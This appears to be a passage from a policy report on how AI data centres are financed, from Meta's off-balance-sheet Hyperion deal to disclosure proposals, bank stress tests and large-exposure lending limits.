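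Blue Owl's share of the costs is 80 per cent, or about $21.6 billion. The notes raised $5.7 billion more than that, and the extra money probably pays the interest, about $1.8 billion a year, until Meta's rent begins in 2029.

A few large investors bought most of the notes. According to The Real Deal (2025), the bond manager PIMCO bought about $18 billion in Beignet's original sale and soon resold more than $1 billion. By then the price had risen by more than 10 per cent. BlackRock bought over $3 billion, according to *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new* (Goldman, 2025).

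These investors were mainly trusting Meta. The rating agency S&P gave the notes an A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advised on the financing, explained that a bond's rating follows the tenant's when a hyperscaler with a strong rating leases a whole campus and guarantees the rent.

The notes still cost more than Meta's own debt. MTS puts their yield at 2.25 percentage points above American government bonds, while PitchBook reported that Meta's bonds due in 2054 were trading at 0.94 points above. On $27.3 billion, the 1.3-point difference comes to about $360 million in the first year. Meta pays this indirectly, through its rent, in return for keeping the debt off its balance sheet and being free to leave.

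The deal also gave Meta access to outside capital. Sean McDevitt, a consultant whose firm advised Meta on it, told Goldman that with such funding "you’re not limited to your own free cash flow generation", and compared the arrangement to buying a bigger house with a mortgage.

### Where the rent goes, and who loses if Meta leaves

Meta's leases run for four years from 2029, and Meta can renew them for up to 20 years in total. In a quarterly filing, Meta (2026) put its rent for the first four years at $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year.

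In a typical early year, Meta pays that $3.1 billion to the joint venture. MTS estimates that Beignet owes its noteholders $2.3 billion to $2.4 billion a year. At first, about $1.8 billion of this is interest, and the rest repays part of the loan. That leaves roughly $0.7 billion for any costs the venture bears and for its owners, so some of the rent returns to Meta. PIMCO and BlackRock invest mostly for clients. A pension fund that owned $100 million of the notes would receive about $6.6 million in interest that year and get back about $2 million of its loan.

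Meta's residual value guarantee protects the lenders if Meta ends a lease during the first 16 years and certain other conditions are met. The guaranteed values total about $28 billion at first and fall over time. If each renewal lasts four years, Meta can leave after 4, 8, 12 or 16 years, and the guarantee covers all four dates.

The table shows what might happen if Meta left in 2033. The real schedule is private, so the table assumes that the guaranteed value has fallen to $25 billion and that Beignet still owes $24 billion. It also assumes that noteholders are paid first.

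| Sale price of the campus | Meta pays under the guarantee | Noteholders receive | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | Nothing | $24 billion | $6 billion |
| $15 billion | $10 billion | $24 billion | $1 billion |
| $5 billion | $20 billion | $24 billion | $1 billion |

Meta would bear almost all of the loss from a fall in the campus's value, though Blue Owl's investors could lose much of their stake and the profits they expected from later rent. Meta could afford a $20 billion payment, since its operations generated $32 billion of cash in the first three months of 2026. It puts its maximum exposure at $45.99 billion, which includes its stake, rent, remaining construction costs and the full $28 billion guarantee. It would lose that much only if the campus became worthless.

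Noteholders would risk losses if Meta could not pay, or if it successfully argued that the conditions of the guarantee had not been met. Their repayment also depends on the order of payment, because Meta owes the guarantee to the joint venture, while the noteholders lent to Beignet. If the venture divided $25 billion according to ownership, Beignet would receive $20 billion and its noteholders would be $4 billion short. S&P's rating suggests that the contracts prevent this, but the public cannot check them.

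### Why Meta does not report the debt as its own

A company normally consolidates a business it controls, which means it adds the business's assets and debts to its own accounts. Meta had $58.75 billion of long-term debt at the end of March 2026, so adding Beignet's notes would have increased that debt by almost half.

Special-purpose vehicles need their own test of control, because the contracts often matter more than the shareholders' votes. In *Beyond the hype*, deepquarry and McKenna explain that a company must consolidate a vehicle if it meets two conditions. It must have the power to direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's economic performance, and it must stand to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant to the vehicle. Meta's guarantee and 20 per cent stake leave little doubt that it meets the second condition, so whether it must consolidate the vehicle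 depends on the first.

Meta manages the construction and the property, and has leased every building. But it told investors that the venture's performance depends most on decisions about what happens to the campus if Meta leaves, such as finding new tenants or selling the buildings. Meta does not control those decisions, so it does not consolidate the venture. Jonathan Weil, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist who questioned Enron's accounts in 2000, found some of Meta's assumptions implausible for a site designed around Meta's own needs. Even if Meta is unlikely to leave, its departure could still affect the campus's value more than any other event, because a site this specialised could lose a great deal of value without its only tenant.

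Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the accounting but described this judgement as "especially challenging" to audit. Several commentators treated the remark as a warning. Deepquarry and McKenna disagree, because auditors must report difficult judgements of this kind, and reporting one does not imply that the company was wrong.

Two other accounting rules keep most of the lease off the balance sheet. *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's, 2026) explains how they combine. A company counts the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70 per cent. It records a guarantee payment as a liability only if it is "probable" that the lease will end and that it will have to pay. Suppose Meta thinks it has a 65 per cent chance of renewing. Renewal is then not "reasonably certain",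 and leaving, at 35 per cent, is not "probable", so Meta records no liability for either, even though it will have to do one or the other and either could cost it more than $10 billion.

The rating agencies disagree about how to treat the guarantee. S&P, which Beignet hired, does not count it as part of Meta's debt because an outside appraiser valued the campus well above the guaranteed sum, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). Moody's may add an estimate of the guarantee's likely cost to its own measure of a company's debt. S&P's argument depends heavily on the appraisal, and an appraisal made during an AI boom is weak evidence of what the campus would sell for after Meta decided it no longer needed it.

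### What the public can see, and what stays hidden

In July 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet debt at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. In *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, Stanciuc (2026) compared the practice to Enron's but noted that it was all legal. In *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, Leung (2026) found every part of the total in the companies' public filings. About half was leases that had not yet begun, and the rest was commitments to buy or build things. Leung is right that the companies had not hidden these sums and that calling them all debt is misleading.

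However, the published totals show little about individual projects. Meta reported $182.88 billion of leases not yet begun at the end of March 2026, covering data centres and network equipment, with terms of one to 30 years. By the end of June the figure was $279 billion, and Meta signed about $68 billion more in July, according to Arkolith. Hyperion accounts for only $12.31 billion, because Meta counts just the first four years. Staying for all 20 years at the same rent would cost about $62 billion. The lease total therefore understates how much Meta may spend on a campus it plans to use for longer than four years.

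Hyperion is unusual in having its own paragraph in Meta's accounts. MTS counted roughly a dozen named American AI campuses of at least one gigawatt under construction in May 2026, and found a full published credit opinion only for Hyperion. But even for Hyperion, Beignet sold its notes privately to large institutions, under an exemption from the SEC's usual registration rules. The public cannot read the offering documents that were available to those investors.

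How much outsiders can learn about the lenders depends on who holds the debt. Business development companies must list each loan in their quarterly reports, with its interest rate and estimated value. American life insurers list each bond they hold in annual statements to state regulators, and mutual funds publish their holdings. A patient researcher could identify many of Beignet's noteholders from these filings. Private credit funds disclose much less to the public. Their managers report to the SEC on Form PF, which is confidential and covers matters such as a fund's size, borrowing and broad types of investment.

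| Information about a deal like Hyperion | The public | Investors who buy the notes | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four years' rent, starting guarantee, maximum exposure | Yes, if the company considers the deal important enough to report separately | Yes | Yes |
| Full lease, yearly guarantee schedule, order of payment | No | Most of it, in confidence | Through the firms they supervise |
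| Who holds the debt now | Partly, from insurers' and funds' filings | Partly | Partly, with no single authority holding a full list |
| Banks' credit lines to the vehicle or its investors | Rarely | Sometimes | Bank supervisors can find out |
| How many chips the site holds and which models they train | Only what the company announces | Little | Not through financial reporting |

The disclosure gaps matter most for losses that pass from one lender to another. The BIS economists point out that banks often give these vehicles credit lines, and that trouble could spread if a vehicle could not refinance its debt, if private lenders withdrew, or if several guarantees fell due together. Hyperion's debt is repaid gradually, which largely removes the refinancing problem. Outsiders cannot tell from the companies' lease totals how many other vehicles repay their debt this way.

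Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, made a similar point about private credit in November 2025. According to Treasury Today's *Fed governors explore AI financial-stability risk* (2025), she said that surprise losses become more likely when the size and complexity of lending are not transparent, though she regarded the financial system as sound overall.

### What happened after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, after using special-purpose vehicles, some of them run by its finance chief, to conceal debts and losses. At the time, a company could generally leave such a vehicle off its balance sheet if outside investors supplied equity worth at least 3 per cent of the vehicle's assets, but some of Enron's vehicles failed to meet even this requirement.

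Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which directed the SEC to make companies disclose important off-balance-sheet arrangements. In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting rules, introduced a stricter test that required a company to consolidate a vehicle if the company bore most of the vehicle's expected losses or would receive most of its expected gains.

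Banks still kept many vehicles off their balance sheets. FASB exempted some that held securitised loans and followed fixed instructions. For other vehicles, banks found outside investors to take most of the expected losses, although the banks would still have to help in a severe crisis. Structured investment vehicles and similar companies borrowed for weeks or months at a time to buy mortgage securities and other long-term debt. When their lenders stopped renewing the loans in the summer of 2007, banks had to rescue many of them. Citigroup took its structured investment vehicles onto its balance sheet that December, although it had no contractual duty to.

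In 2009 FASB removed the exemption and adopted the present test of power and benefits. American bank regulators also required banks to hold capital against the vehicles they now had to consolidate. A later standard, which large companies adopted in 2019, puts most ordinary leases on the balance sheet once they begin. But in 2020 the SEC stopped requiring companies to provide a table of their contractual obligations, as they had since 2003, on the grounds that much of the information appeared elsewhere.

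Comparisons with both episodes are now common. The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), an opinion article, argues that Hyperion repeats a mistake from before the 2008 crisis by moving risk off the balance sheet. The comparisons are only partly fair. Beignet borrowed for more than 20 years, so its lenders cannot demand their money back in a panic, and Meta has published its guarantee, whereas Enron misled investors about its vehicles. Hyperion still shows a weakness in the 2009 test. The 2003 test depended on who would bear most of the losses, so Meta's guarantee might well have forced it to consolidate. Under the 2009 test, Meta can promise to cover nearly all of a fall in the data centre's value and still keep the debt off its balance sheet, because it does not control what would happen after it left.

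History also suggests that disclosure alone does little to restrain borrowing. Off-balance-sheet vehicles kept growing after the reforms of 2002 and 2003. The 2009 changes had more effect because consolidation required banks to hold more capital. Meta is not a bank, so consolidating Hyperion would make its accounts look worse without requiring it to hold more capital.

### Proposals for fuller disclosure

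In their January 2026 letter, Senator Warren and three colleagues used Hyperion as their example of opaque financing. According to the Senate Banking Committee, the senators believe such deals make it easier for companies "to obscure the true nature of their balance sheets". Warren argued that companies can borrow more if they look less indebted than they are, according to Bisnow's *4 Democratic Senators Call On Treasury Secretary To Probe Data Center Debt*. The senators asked FSOC, the committee of American financial regulators, to work with the Treasury to compel data from financial institutions. Warren's AI Bubble Transparency Act would turn this request into a legal duty.

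Another suggestion, from Moody's, is that a company should tell investors when the expected payout on a guarantee changes significantly, even if the company still thinks the lease will probably continue. This modest change would be useful because a rising estimate would be a sign to lenders that a campus was losing value.

According to deepquarry and McKenna, a member of the SEC's accounting staff said at a conference in December 2025 that data centre deals required careful judgement about control, leases and how long the assets would last. Law Street Media's *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta* reported that William Edick, a Washington securities lawyer, filed two freedom-of-information requests with the SEC in July 2026 about Meta's and Google's accounting for data centre financing.

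Leung's findings support the objection to new rules that investors already have the main totals and often misread them. More numbers could make this worse. Deepquarry and McKenna also cite research suggesting that auditors' reports on difficult judgements give investors little new information. These objections are strongest against a rule that would only produce another large total. They do not address the missing details of individual deals, such as who is entitled to a guarantee payment and when the guaranteed value falls.

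Companies can also object that publishing a lease would reveal their costs and plans to competitors. Confidential reporting to the OFR, as the Warren bill proposes, would largely avoid this, but it would help supervisors more than investors, who would see only the published findings. New duties for private funds could face a legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court struck down SEC rules that would have required fund managers to give their investors regular statements of fees and performance.

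### Would disclosure slow building or speed it up?

Disclosure raises the cost of borrowing if lenders discover that a project is riskier than they thought, and lowers it if they discover that the project is safer or become less uncertain about it. The net effect will vary between borrowers.

Meta repeated the Hyperion structure in July 2026, after months of public argument about it. Meta (2026) announced that BlackRock's funds would own 80 per cent of a $14 billion campus in El Paso, Texas, with $12.5 billion in debt financing and a guarantee that starts at about $13 billion. Meta published the guarantee's opening value in the announcement, which it had not done for Hyperion.

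Investors were less keen on the El Paso debt than on Hyperion's. They ordered 1.6 times the amount on offer, when the average for bond sales that year was closer to four times, according to Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields* (2026). The debt yielded 7.534 per cent, or 2.875 percentage points above government bonds, compared with 2.25 points above for Hyperion. The wider gap adds about $78 million a year to the cost of the debt.

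Public scrutiny does not explain the whole increase. Technology companies had sold so much debt that investors were tiring of it, and the companies' existing bonds had fallen in price. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) reported that Meta was also paying more to borrow through ordinary bonds by April, when it sold $25 billion of them. The El Paso notes still sold, and their price rose when trading began.

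Even a much larger penalty would probably not stop Meta. Another full percentage point on Hyperion's debt would cost about $273 million in the first year, and Meta spent $19 billion on property and equipment in the first three months of 2026. It could also borrow in its own name. IFR reported that bankers were concerned that Moody's opinion could make financing vehicles less attractive and force hyperscalers to keep more debt on their books. But IFR saw little immediate threat to the credit ratings of Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft.

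Oracle is more vulnerable, because its credit rating is lower: IFR described it as two notches above junk. If fuller disclosure led rating agencies to count more of Oracle's leases as debt, a downgrade could make its borrowing much more expensive. This could affect frontier AI directly, because OpenAI has a large contract with Oracle and might then wait longer for computing capacity or buy it from a supplier with a stronger balance sheet.

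Fuller disclosure could well make borrowing cheaper for Meta. Hyperion's notes yield 1.3 percentage points more than Meta's own bonds, perhaps partly because the documents are private and the notes have only one credit rating. Each tenth of a point removed from that gap would save about $27 million in the first year. Disclosure would also ease Barr's worry about hidden losses, so good projects would be more likely to keep their funding in a panic. It would most likely shift building towards companies with strong finances and reduce the total only slightly.

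### Using financial records to find large computing sites

Financial records may be more useful to AI regulators as a source of information than as a way to slow the buildout. A government that wanted to inspect large AI training sites, or check that developers were keeping to an agreed limit, would first need to know where those sites were. Lenders collect much of this information years before a site opens.

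Hyperion's location, tenant, opening date and size are public. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* describes a campus of 2.064 gigawatts. A regulator reading about Hyperion in October 2025 would have had more than three years' notice of its opening. Meta has also announced a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, with the first capacity due in 2028 and Meta as the only initial occupant.

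These details also allow a rough estimate of the site's computing power. Van Nieuwerburgh's costs for a 200-megawatt campus, scaled up to Hyperion's size, come to about $27 billion for the buildings and power connections, close to the actual deal. The same scaling gives about $58 billion for chips and other computing equipment. A regulator could divide this by the price of current chips to estimate how many the site might hold. The estimate would need regular updating because companies change their plans. In July 2026, for example, Meta raised its investment in Hyperion to more than $50 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*).

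The records have serious gaps, though. A hyperscaler that builds with its own cash or ordinary bonds need not tell lenders about each site, and a total for leases does not show where the buildings are. If financial reporting became a way of policing AI, companies that wanted secrecy would have a reason to avoid project loans. The tenant may not be the AI developer, because a cloud company can lease a building and sell the computing power to a laboratory. Loan agreements also do not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

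Confidentiality is another obstacle, because financial supervisors collect data for limited purposes and often cannot share it freely with other agencies. Congress could let the OFR share each site's location, capacity, tenant and opening date while keeping rents and loan terms private. Requiring owners to register any data centre above a certain size would be simpler and would also cover sites that companies pay for with cash. The regulator could then use loan records to help find sites that owners had failed to register.

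## Stress tests of banks and private lenders

Disclosure gives lenders more information about a data centre but leaves them free to finance it. A stress test can go further, because a bank that does badly may have to hold more capital. The Federal Reserve tests large American banks every year, and the Bank of England tests British ones every other year. The Bank of England is also running an exercise on private markets that includes lenders it does not regulate.

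### How a stress test limits lending

The Fed writes a scenario that sets out how far unemployment, share prices, property prices and other measures would move in a hypothetical crisis. It then estimates each bank's losses, revenues, expenses and remaining capital under that scenario, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. The key result is the fall in the bank's capital ratio, which is its common equity (the part of Tier 1 capital that belongs to ordinary shareholders) divided by its risk-weighted assets.

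That fall determines the bank's stress capital buffer, which it must hold on top of a minimum ratio of 4.5 per cent. The buffer equals the projected fall plus a year of planned dividends, and cannot be lower than 2.5 per cent. The largest banks must add a surcharge, which the example below leaves out.

A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $10 billion of capital. It has lent $5 billion to data centre developers, at a risk weight of 100 per cent, and plans to pay $0.5 billion in dividends. It loses $3 billion in a normal recession scenario. The table shows what happens if the scenario also includes an AI bust, in which the data centre loans lose a further 10 or 30 per cent of their value. The bank aims to keep its capital ratio one percentage point above its requirement so that one bad quarter does not put it in breach.

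| Per cent of risk-weighted assets | Recession only | With a further 10% loss on data centre loans | With a further 30% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio at the start | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Lowest ratio in the scenario | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Stress capital buffer (the fall plus 0.5 for dividends) | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Total requirement (4.5 plus the buffer) | 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| What the bank wants to hold | 9.0 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

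The bank already has enough capital for a 10 per cent loss, but it has $0.5 billion less than it wants for a 30 per cent loss.

A profitable bank could meet a stricter capital requirement by keeping more of its earnings instead of lending less. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, told MPs in July 2026 that banks do not have a fixed amount of capital and can choose how much of their earnings to reinvest, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He was arguing against lighter rules, but his point also applies to stricter ones.

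The bank could also reduce its lending. It would have to cut about $1.4 billion of data centre loans, or about $9 billion of loans that lose nothing in the scenario. Data centre loans are the obvious choice because cutting them also removes their projected losses. To make another $100 data centre loan, the bank would need about $35.50 of capital, compared with $5.50 for a loan with no projected loss, and it would charge the borrower more as a result.

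A severe scenario can therefore discourage a particular kind of lending, but only at banks with little capital to spare. In the Bank of England's 2025 test, the major British banks' combined capital ratio fell from 14.5 to 11 per cent, and no bank had to strengthen its position, according to its *Financial Stability Report* (2025). Randall Kroszner, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told the same MPs that most banks were now "getting an A".

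### The Federal Reserve's annual test

The Fed's 2026 test covered 32 large banks. In its scenario, a severe global recession raises American unemployment to 10 per cent, while house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices by 39 per cent, according to Particle.news' *Fed Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Scenarios, Freezes Capital Buffers Until 2027*. None of these headline assumptions is specific to AI.

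Banks would lose money on data centres in such a slump too, but a 39 per cent fall in the value of the average commercial building may be a poor guide to the loss on a campus designed for one tenant. The Fed's loss models also rely heavily on past experience, and banks have not yet been through a large data centre bust.

AI debt is also spread across several categories of loan. A construction loan secured on a data centre is a property loan, a credit line to Oracle is a corporate loan, and a credit line to a private credit fund is a loan to a financial company. All three might depend on OpenAI paying its bills. If the Fed projects losses on each category separately, using the general state of the economy, it will miss this shared dependence.

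In October 2025 the Fed proposed to make the test more transparent. A staff memo, Federal Reserve (2025), described a process for publishing the models and each year's scenarios for comment. The proposal would also change the data that banks report, dropping some items and adding others to capture risks better. The Fed could use such a change to ask banks which of their loans depend on data centre tenants.

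In February, the Fed completed the 2026 scenarios with few changes, and its board voted to leave banks' stress capital buffers as they were until 2027, when it can calculate new ones with models that take public comments into account (Federal Reserve, 2026). The 2026 test therefore could not raise any bank's buffer, however large the losses it projected.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the pause would let the Fed correct any deficiencies in its models. In a speech later that month, she called for clearer and more consistent supervision, particularly in stress testing and capital requirements, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed supervisory shift toward transparency could steady markets and credit outlook* (2026).

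Critics fear that consultation will make the tests too easy. A letter to the Fed about oil shocks, which the Senate Banking Committee published in May 2026, objected that the Fed was asking for public comment on the scenarios for its annual test, which it had never done before. The letter argued that scenarios must be "more severe than current anticipated conditions" to prepare banks for a crisis.

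The reforms would make it harder to add an AI shock quietly. The Fed now has a new model for producing the scenario's main economic figures. In earlier years it used a similar model but adjusted the results by judgement to fit the story it wanted to test, according to the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications*. To single out data centres under the new process, the Fed would have to explain why in public, and banks and technology companies could object before the test began.

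Publishing the models could also change how banks respond to an AI shock. A bank that knew how much capital a data centre loan would require could include that cost in the loan's price from the start. It could also try to avoid the charge, perhaps by lending to a private credit fund that then lent to the developer, if the Fed's models projected smaller losses on loans to funds.

### Would an AI scenario raise capital requirements?

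In November 2026 Fed chairman Kevin Warsh described three ways AI might affect the American economy, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026). In the best case, AI raises productivity, growth stays above its long-run average and almost everyone who wants a job has one. In the second, growth is also strong, but automation puts more people out of work. In the third, investors lose confidence in the returns from AI after years of heavy spending, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Fed staff are also planning for attacks on critical infrastructure.

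Warsh called the three cases illustrations rather than forecasts and linked them to monetary policy, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). They do not determine how much capital banks must hold. The third could be the basis for a future stress test, but the Fed would first have to decide how far share prices and loan values fall in that scenario.

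In the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, staff modelled a similar crash. They assumed that American shares fall by 45 per cent over six quarters, that the extra interest companies pay to borrow rises by 3.5 percentage points, and that the dollar stays weaker. British GDP falls by 2.2 per cent as a result. Higher borrowing costs account for about half of that fall and lower share prices for just over a third.

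The staff concluded that the economic damage was no worse than in the Bank's 2024 and 2025 stress tests, which British banks had withstood. If so, adding this AI crash to the main test would probably not raise capital requirements.

However, the staff estimated the effect on the whole British economy. A bank that had lent heavily to neoclouds could lose far more than a typical bank in the same crash. Supervisors can deal with such a bank individually. Bailey told MPs that banks can face higher capital requirements if they have "greater concentrations of risk in particular activities". Raising the requirement for one heavily exposed bank would be easier to justify than testing every bank against an AI shock, but it would restrain less lending.

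### What earlier tests did to lending

Research on earlier stress tests suggests that they change which borrowers get credit. *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés et al., 2020) compared American banks by how severely the Fed's tests affected them. The hardest-hit banks moved their small business lending from riskier areas to safer ones and raised interest rates. They mainly charged more where they had branches and lent less where they had none. Total lending to small businesses did not fall, apparently because smaller banks outside the tests took over some of it.

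*Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) compared banks that took stress tests with banks that did not, and found that the tested banks reduced their supply of credit, especially to riskier borrowers.

A European study found more harm to borrowers. In 2011 the European Banking Authority told a group of large banks to raise their core capital ratios to 9 per cent. It chose the largest banks in each country, so some banks in the group were no bigger than exempt banks in other countries. Gropp, Mosk, Ongena and colleagues (2019) compared these similar banks in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements*. Those in the group increased their ratios by cutting risk-weighted assets, including loans to companies, rather than by raising new capital. Companies that depended on them then invested less and grew more slowly.

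Much of the difference may come from whether other lenders could step in. The European banks cut back during the euro crisis, when many of their competitors were also weak. A developer that loses a bank loan in 2026 can try a private credit fund, although these funds have become more reluctant to lend.

The effect of stress tests on lending is also uncertain. Bassett and Berrospide (2018), in *The Impact of Post Stress Tests Capital on Bank Lending*, compared the capital implied by the Fed's models with that implied by banks' own models. Banks for which the Fed's results were stricter did not seem to expand their lending unduly slowly.

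None of these studies examined a scenario aimed at a single industry, so they cannot show how much an AI shock in a stress test would reduce data centre lending. They do suggest that neoclouds and small developers would be affected first, because tested banks tend to avoid riskier borrowers. Microsoft or Alphabet would probably notice little change.

### The Bank of England's exercise on private markets

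In December 2025 the Bank of England announced an exercise on private markets, including some lenders that the usual stress tests leave out. Private markets include private credit and private equity (funds that buy whole companies, usually with borrowed money). Private lenders have grown so much that nobody knows how they would behave in a severe recession, and the Bank wants to find out whether they would make it worse.

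The Bank of England lists 46 participants in its stress test of private markets. Seventeen are managers of private equity and private credit funds, including Apollo, Ares, Blackstone and KKR. These 17 managers provide about half of private credit to British companies. Eleven participants are banks, and the rest are conventional asset managers, insurers, pension funds and other investors. All take part voluntarily. PE Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets with first-ever sector-wide stress test* reported that the Bank cannot compel the fund managers to take part because it does not regulate private equity or investment funds.

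The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) sets out a five-year scenario. International tensions disrupt trade, energy prices jump and computer components become scarce. British inflation and the Bank's interest rate both peak at 7 per cent. The economy shrinks by 4 per cent, and unemployment eventually reaches 7.5 per cent. British technology companies lose a fifth of their revenue and half of their share value within two years. A large life insurer outside the exercise suffers heavy losses on private investments, which makes investors worry about other insurers.

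In the scenario, investors mark down software companies that AI might displace. Expensive energy and scarce hardware also make AI more costly to use and slow the development of new models. The Bank counts this slowdown, which advocates of slowing frontier AI would welcome, as part of the economic damage because it delays productivity gains that would have helped the recovery.

The exercise has two rounds. Each participant first estimates its losses and says what it would do, such as selling assets, refusing new loans or giving borrowers more time. The Bank of England then combines the answers and tells participants what the others would do, and they may change their plans. For example, if each of ten funds expected to sell loans to the other nine, they would learn in the second round that there were no buyers.

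Most data centre finance falls outside the exercise, which focuses on loans to British companies. It leaves out commercial property, infrastructure, venture capital, and asset-based lending to borrowers other than companies. The Hyperion deal would not count, because the campus is in Louisiana and its lenders rely on rent from a building. Neither Blue Owl, whose funds own most of Hyperion, nor PIMCO, which bought most of the debt, is on the list of participants.

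The Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* included early data from the fund managers, who had invested in or lent to more than 520 British companies. The typical company owed about six times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and similar costs. Only about 5 per cent of the private credit was due for repayment by the end of 2027, but half was due by 2030, so the pressure to refinance would come late in the scenario.

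The Bank planned to share findings from the first round later in 2026 and to publish its final report in the first half of 2027. It will not publish results for individual firms, and the exercise is not meant to test whether any individual firm is sound. AIMA, a trade body for fund managers, told its members that the findings would help inform future policy, supervision and data collection.

Binding rules could follow, but probably not soon. The Bank's first exercise of this kind, which began in 2023, led to work on the market in which hedge funds and others borrow cash for short periods against British government bonds. The Bank published possible reforms in September 2025, including minimum amounts of collateral, and was still considering their costs and benefits in July 2026. Any new rules for private credit would also have to come through the authorities that supervise fund managers,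 or through the banks and insurers that finance the funds.

The Fed has also run exploratory scenarios alongside the annual test, including one in 2025 about trouble at non-bank lenders, but the results did not affect banks' capital requirements. Supervisors therefore have a binding test for banks, but only voluntary or indirect ways to examine the private lenders that could replace them.

An exploratory exercise can still influence lenders. A fund manager that discovers several of its borrowers depend on the same hyperscaler may decide to lend less to the next one. The information might also help authorities justify stronger rules later. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". An exercise that included data centres would show how far trouble at one borrower might spread.

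### Choosing a scenario to discourage one industry

A supervisor who wanted to slow AI could write a scenario harsh enough to make banks stop lending to data centres. The main objection is that investors and depositors would no longer know what a bad result meant. They might think a bank was in danger when it had only lent to an industry the supervisor disliked, or they might start to ignore bad results.

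Past stress tests show that their effect on confidence depends heavily on their credibility. In 2009 the Fed and other American regulators tested 19 large banks and found that ten needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital. Publishing the results helped restore confidence because investors believed them. European tests did much less to restore it. Ireland's two largest banks passed in July 2010, and the Irish government needed an international rescue that November, largely because of its banks' losses. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed in July 2011 and needed a state rescue in October.

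The comparison is imperfect because the European tests were too lenient, whereas a scenario designed to stop AI lending would be too severe. But investors had reason to suspect that something other than financial risk had shaped the European results, and they would have reason to suspect the same of an AI scenario. A future government could also use the precedent against another industry, or protect a favoured one by leaving its risks out of the test.

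The objection does not rule out every AI scenario. Supervisors have often tested topical risks, and central banks have good financial reasons to worry about AI debt. A fair AI shock would be about as severe as the rest of the scenario, rest on published evidence about data centre rents and resale values, and apply to every bank. The Fed's new consultation process could help keep it fair, since outsiders could challenge the assumptions.

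But a fair scenario might not restrain much lending. The Bank of England's AI crash scenario was no worse for the economy than the recessions the Bank had already tested, and the hypothetical bank above could absorb an extra 10 per cent loss on its data centre loans without changing its plans. To make banks cut lending on a large scale, the supervisor might have to assume losses it could not defend as a plausible financial risk.

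## Lending limits and capital charges applied to a data centre loan

Other bank rules limit lending without relying on a crisis scenario. A hypothetical loan shows how much difference they make. A developer's special-purpose vehicle borrows $10 billion to build a one-gigawatt campus, which a hyperscaler has agreed to rent. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the buildings and power connections cost $13 billion, so the developer's investors contribute the remaining $3 billion. The hyperscaler buys the chips and other computing equipment itself for about $28 billion.

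### The limit on lending to one borrower

The large-exposure limit is usually 25 per cent of a bank's Tier 1 capital. American, British and EU rules all take this figure from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation. The American version for large banks dates from the Federal Reserve's *Single-Counterparty Credit Limits for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2018). A bank with $300 billion of Tier 1 capital, roughly as much as JPMorgan Chase, could lend $75 billion to one borrower. The hypothetical loan would use less than a seventh of that limit. A bank with $40 billion of Tier 1 capital would reach its limit with this loan alone.

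The limit rarely restricts loans to ordinary companies. Before completing its 2018 rule, the Fed found very few exposures above even 5 per cent of Tier 1 capital at the banks it would cover, according to *Single-Counterparty Credit Limits*, a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Those figures predate the AI boom, and some banks have probably lent far more to hyperscalers since. But the limit applies to each bank separately, so five banks with $300 billion of Tier 1 capital each could lend one hyperscaler $375 billion between them. American national banks also face an older limit, generally 15 per cent of capital for loans without easily sold collateral, which would be about $45 billion for a bank of this size.

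A regulator could try to make the limit bind by lowering it. In 2018 France capped its largest banks' exposure to any heavily indebted large French company at 5 per cent of their capital. Under a similar cap, the bank with $300 billion of capital could still lend $15 billion to one borrower, enough to finance the whole campus.

### When the vehicle, its tenant and its guarantor count as one borrower

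A limit on lending to each borrower achieves little if a hyperscaler can borrow through a separate vehicle for every campus. eCFR's *Single-Counterparty Credit Limits* (2018), the online text of the American rule, contains several tests for when a bank must add such loans together.

| Link between the hyperscaler and the vehicle | How the bank counts its loan to the vehicle |
|---|---|
| The hyperscaler consolidates the vehicle in its accounts | As a loan to the hyperscaler, whatever the amount |
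| The hyperscaler owns at least 25 per cent of any class of the vehicle's voting shares, or chooses most of its directors | Together with loans to the hyperscaler, if the bank's exposure to either exceeds 5 per cent of Tier 1 capital |
| The hyperscaler provides at least half of the vehicle's revenue | Together with loans to the hyperscaler, under the same 5 per cent condition |
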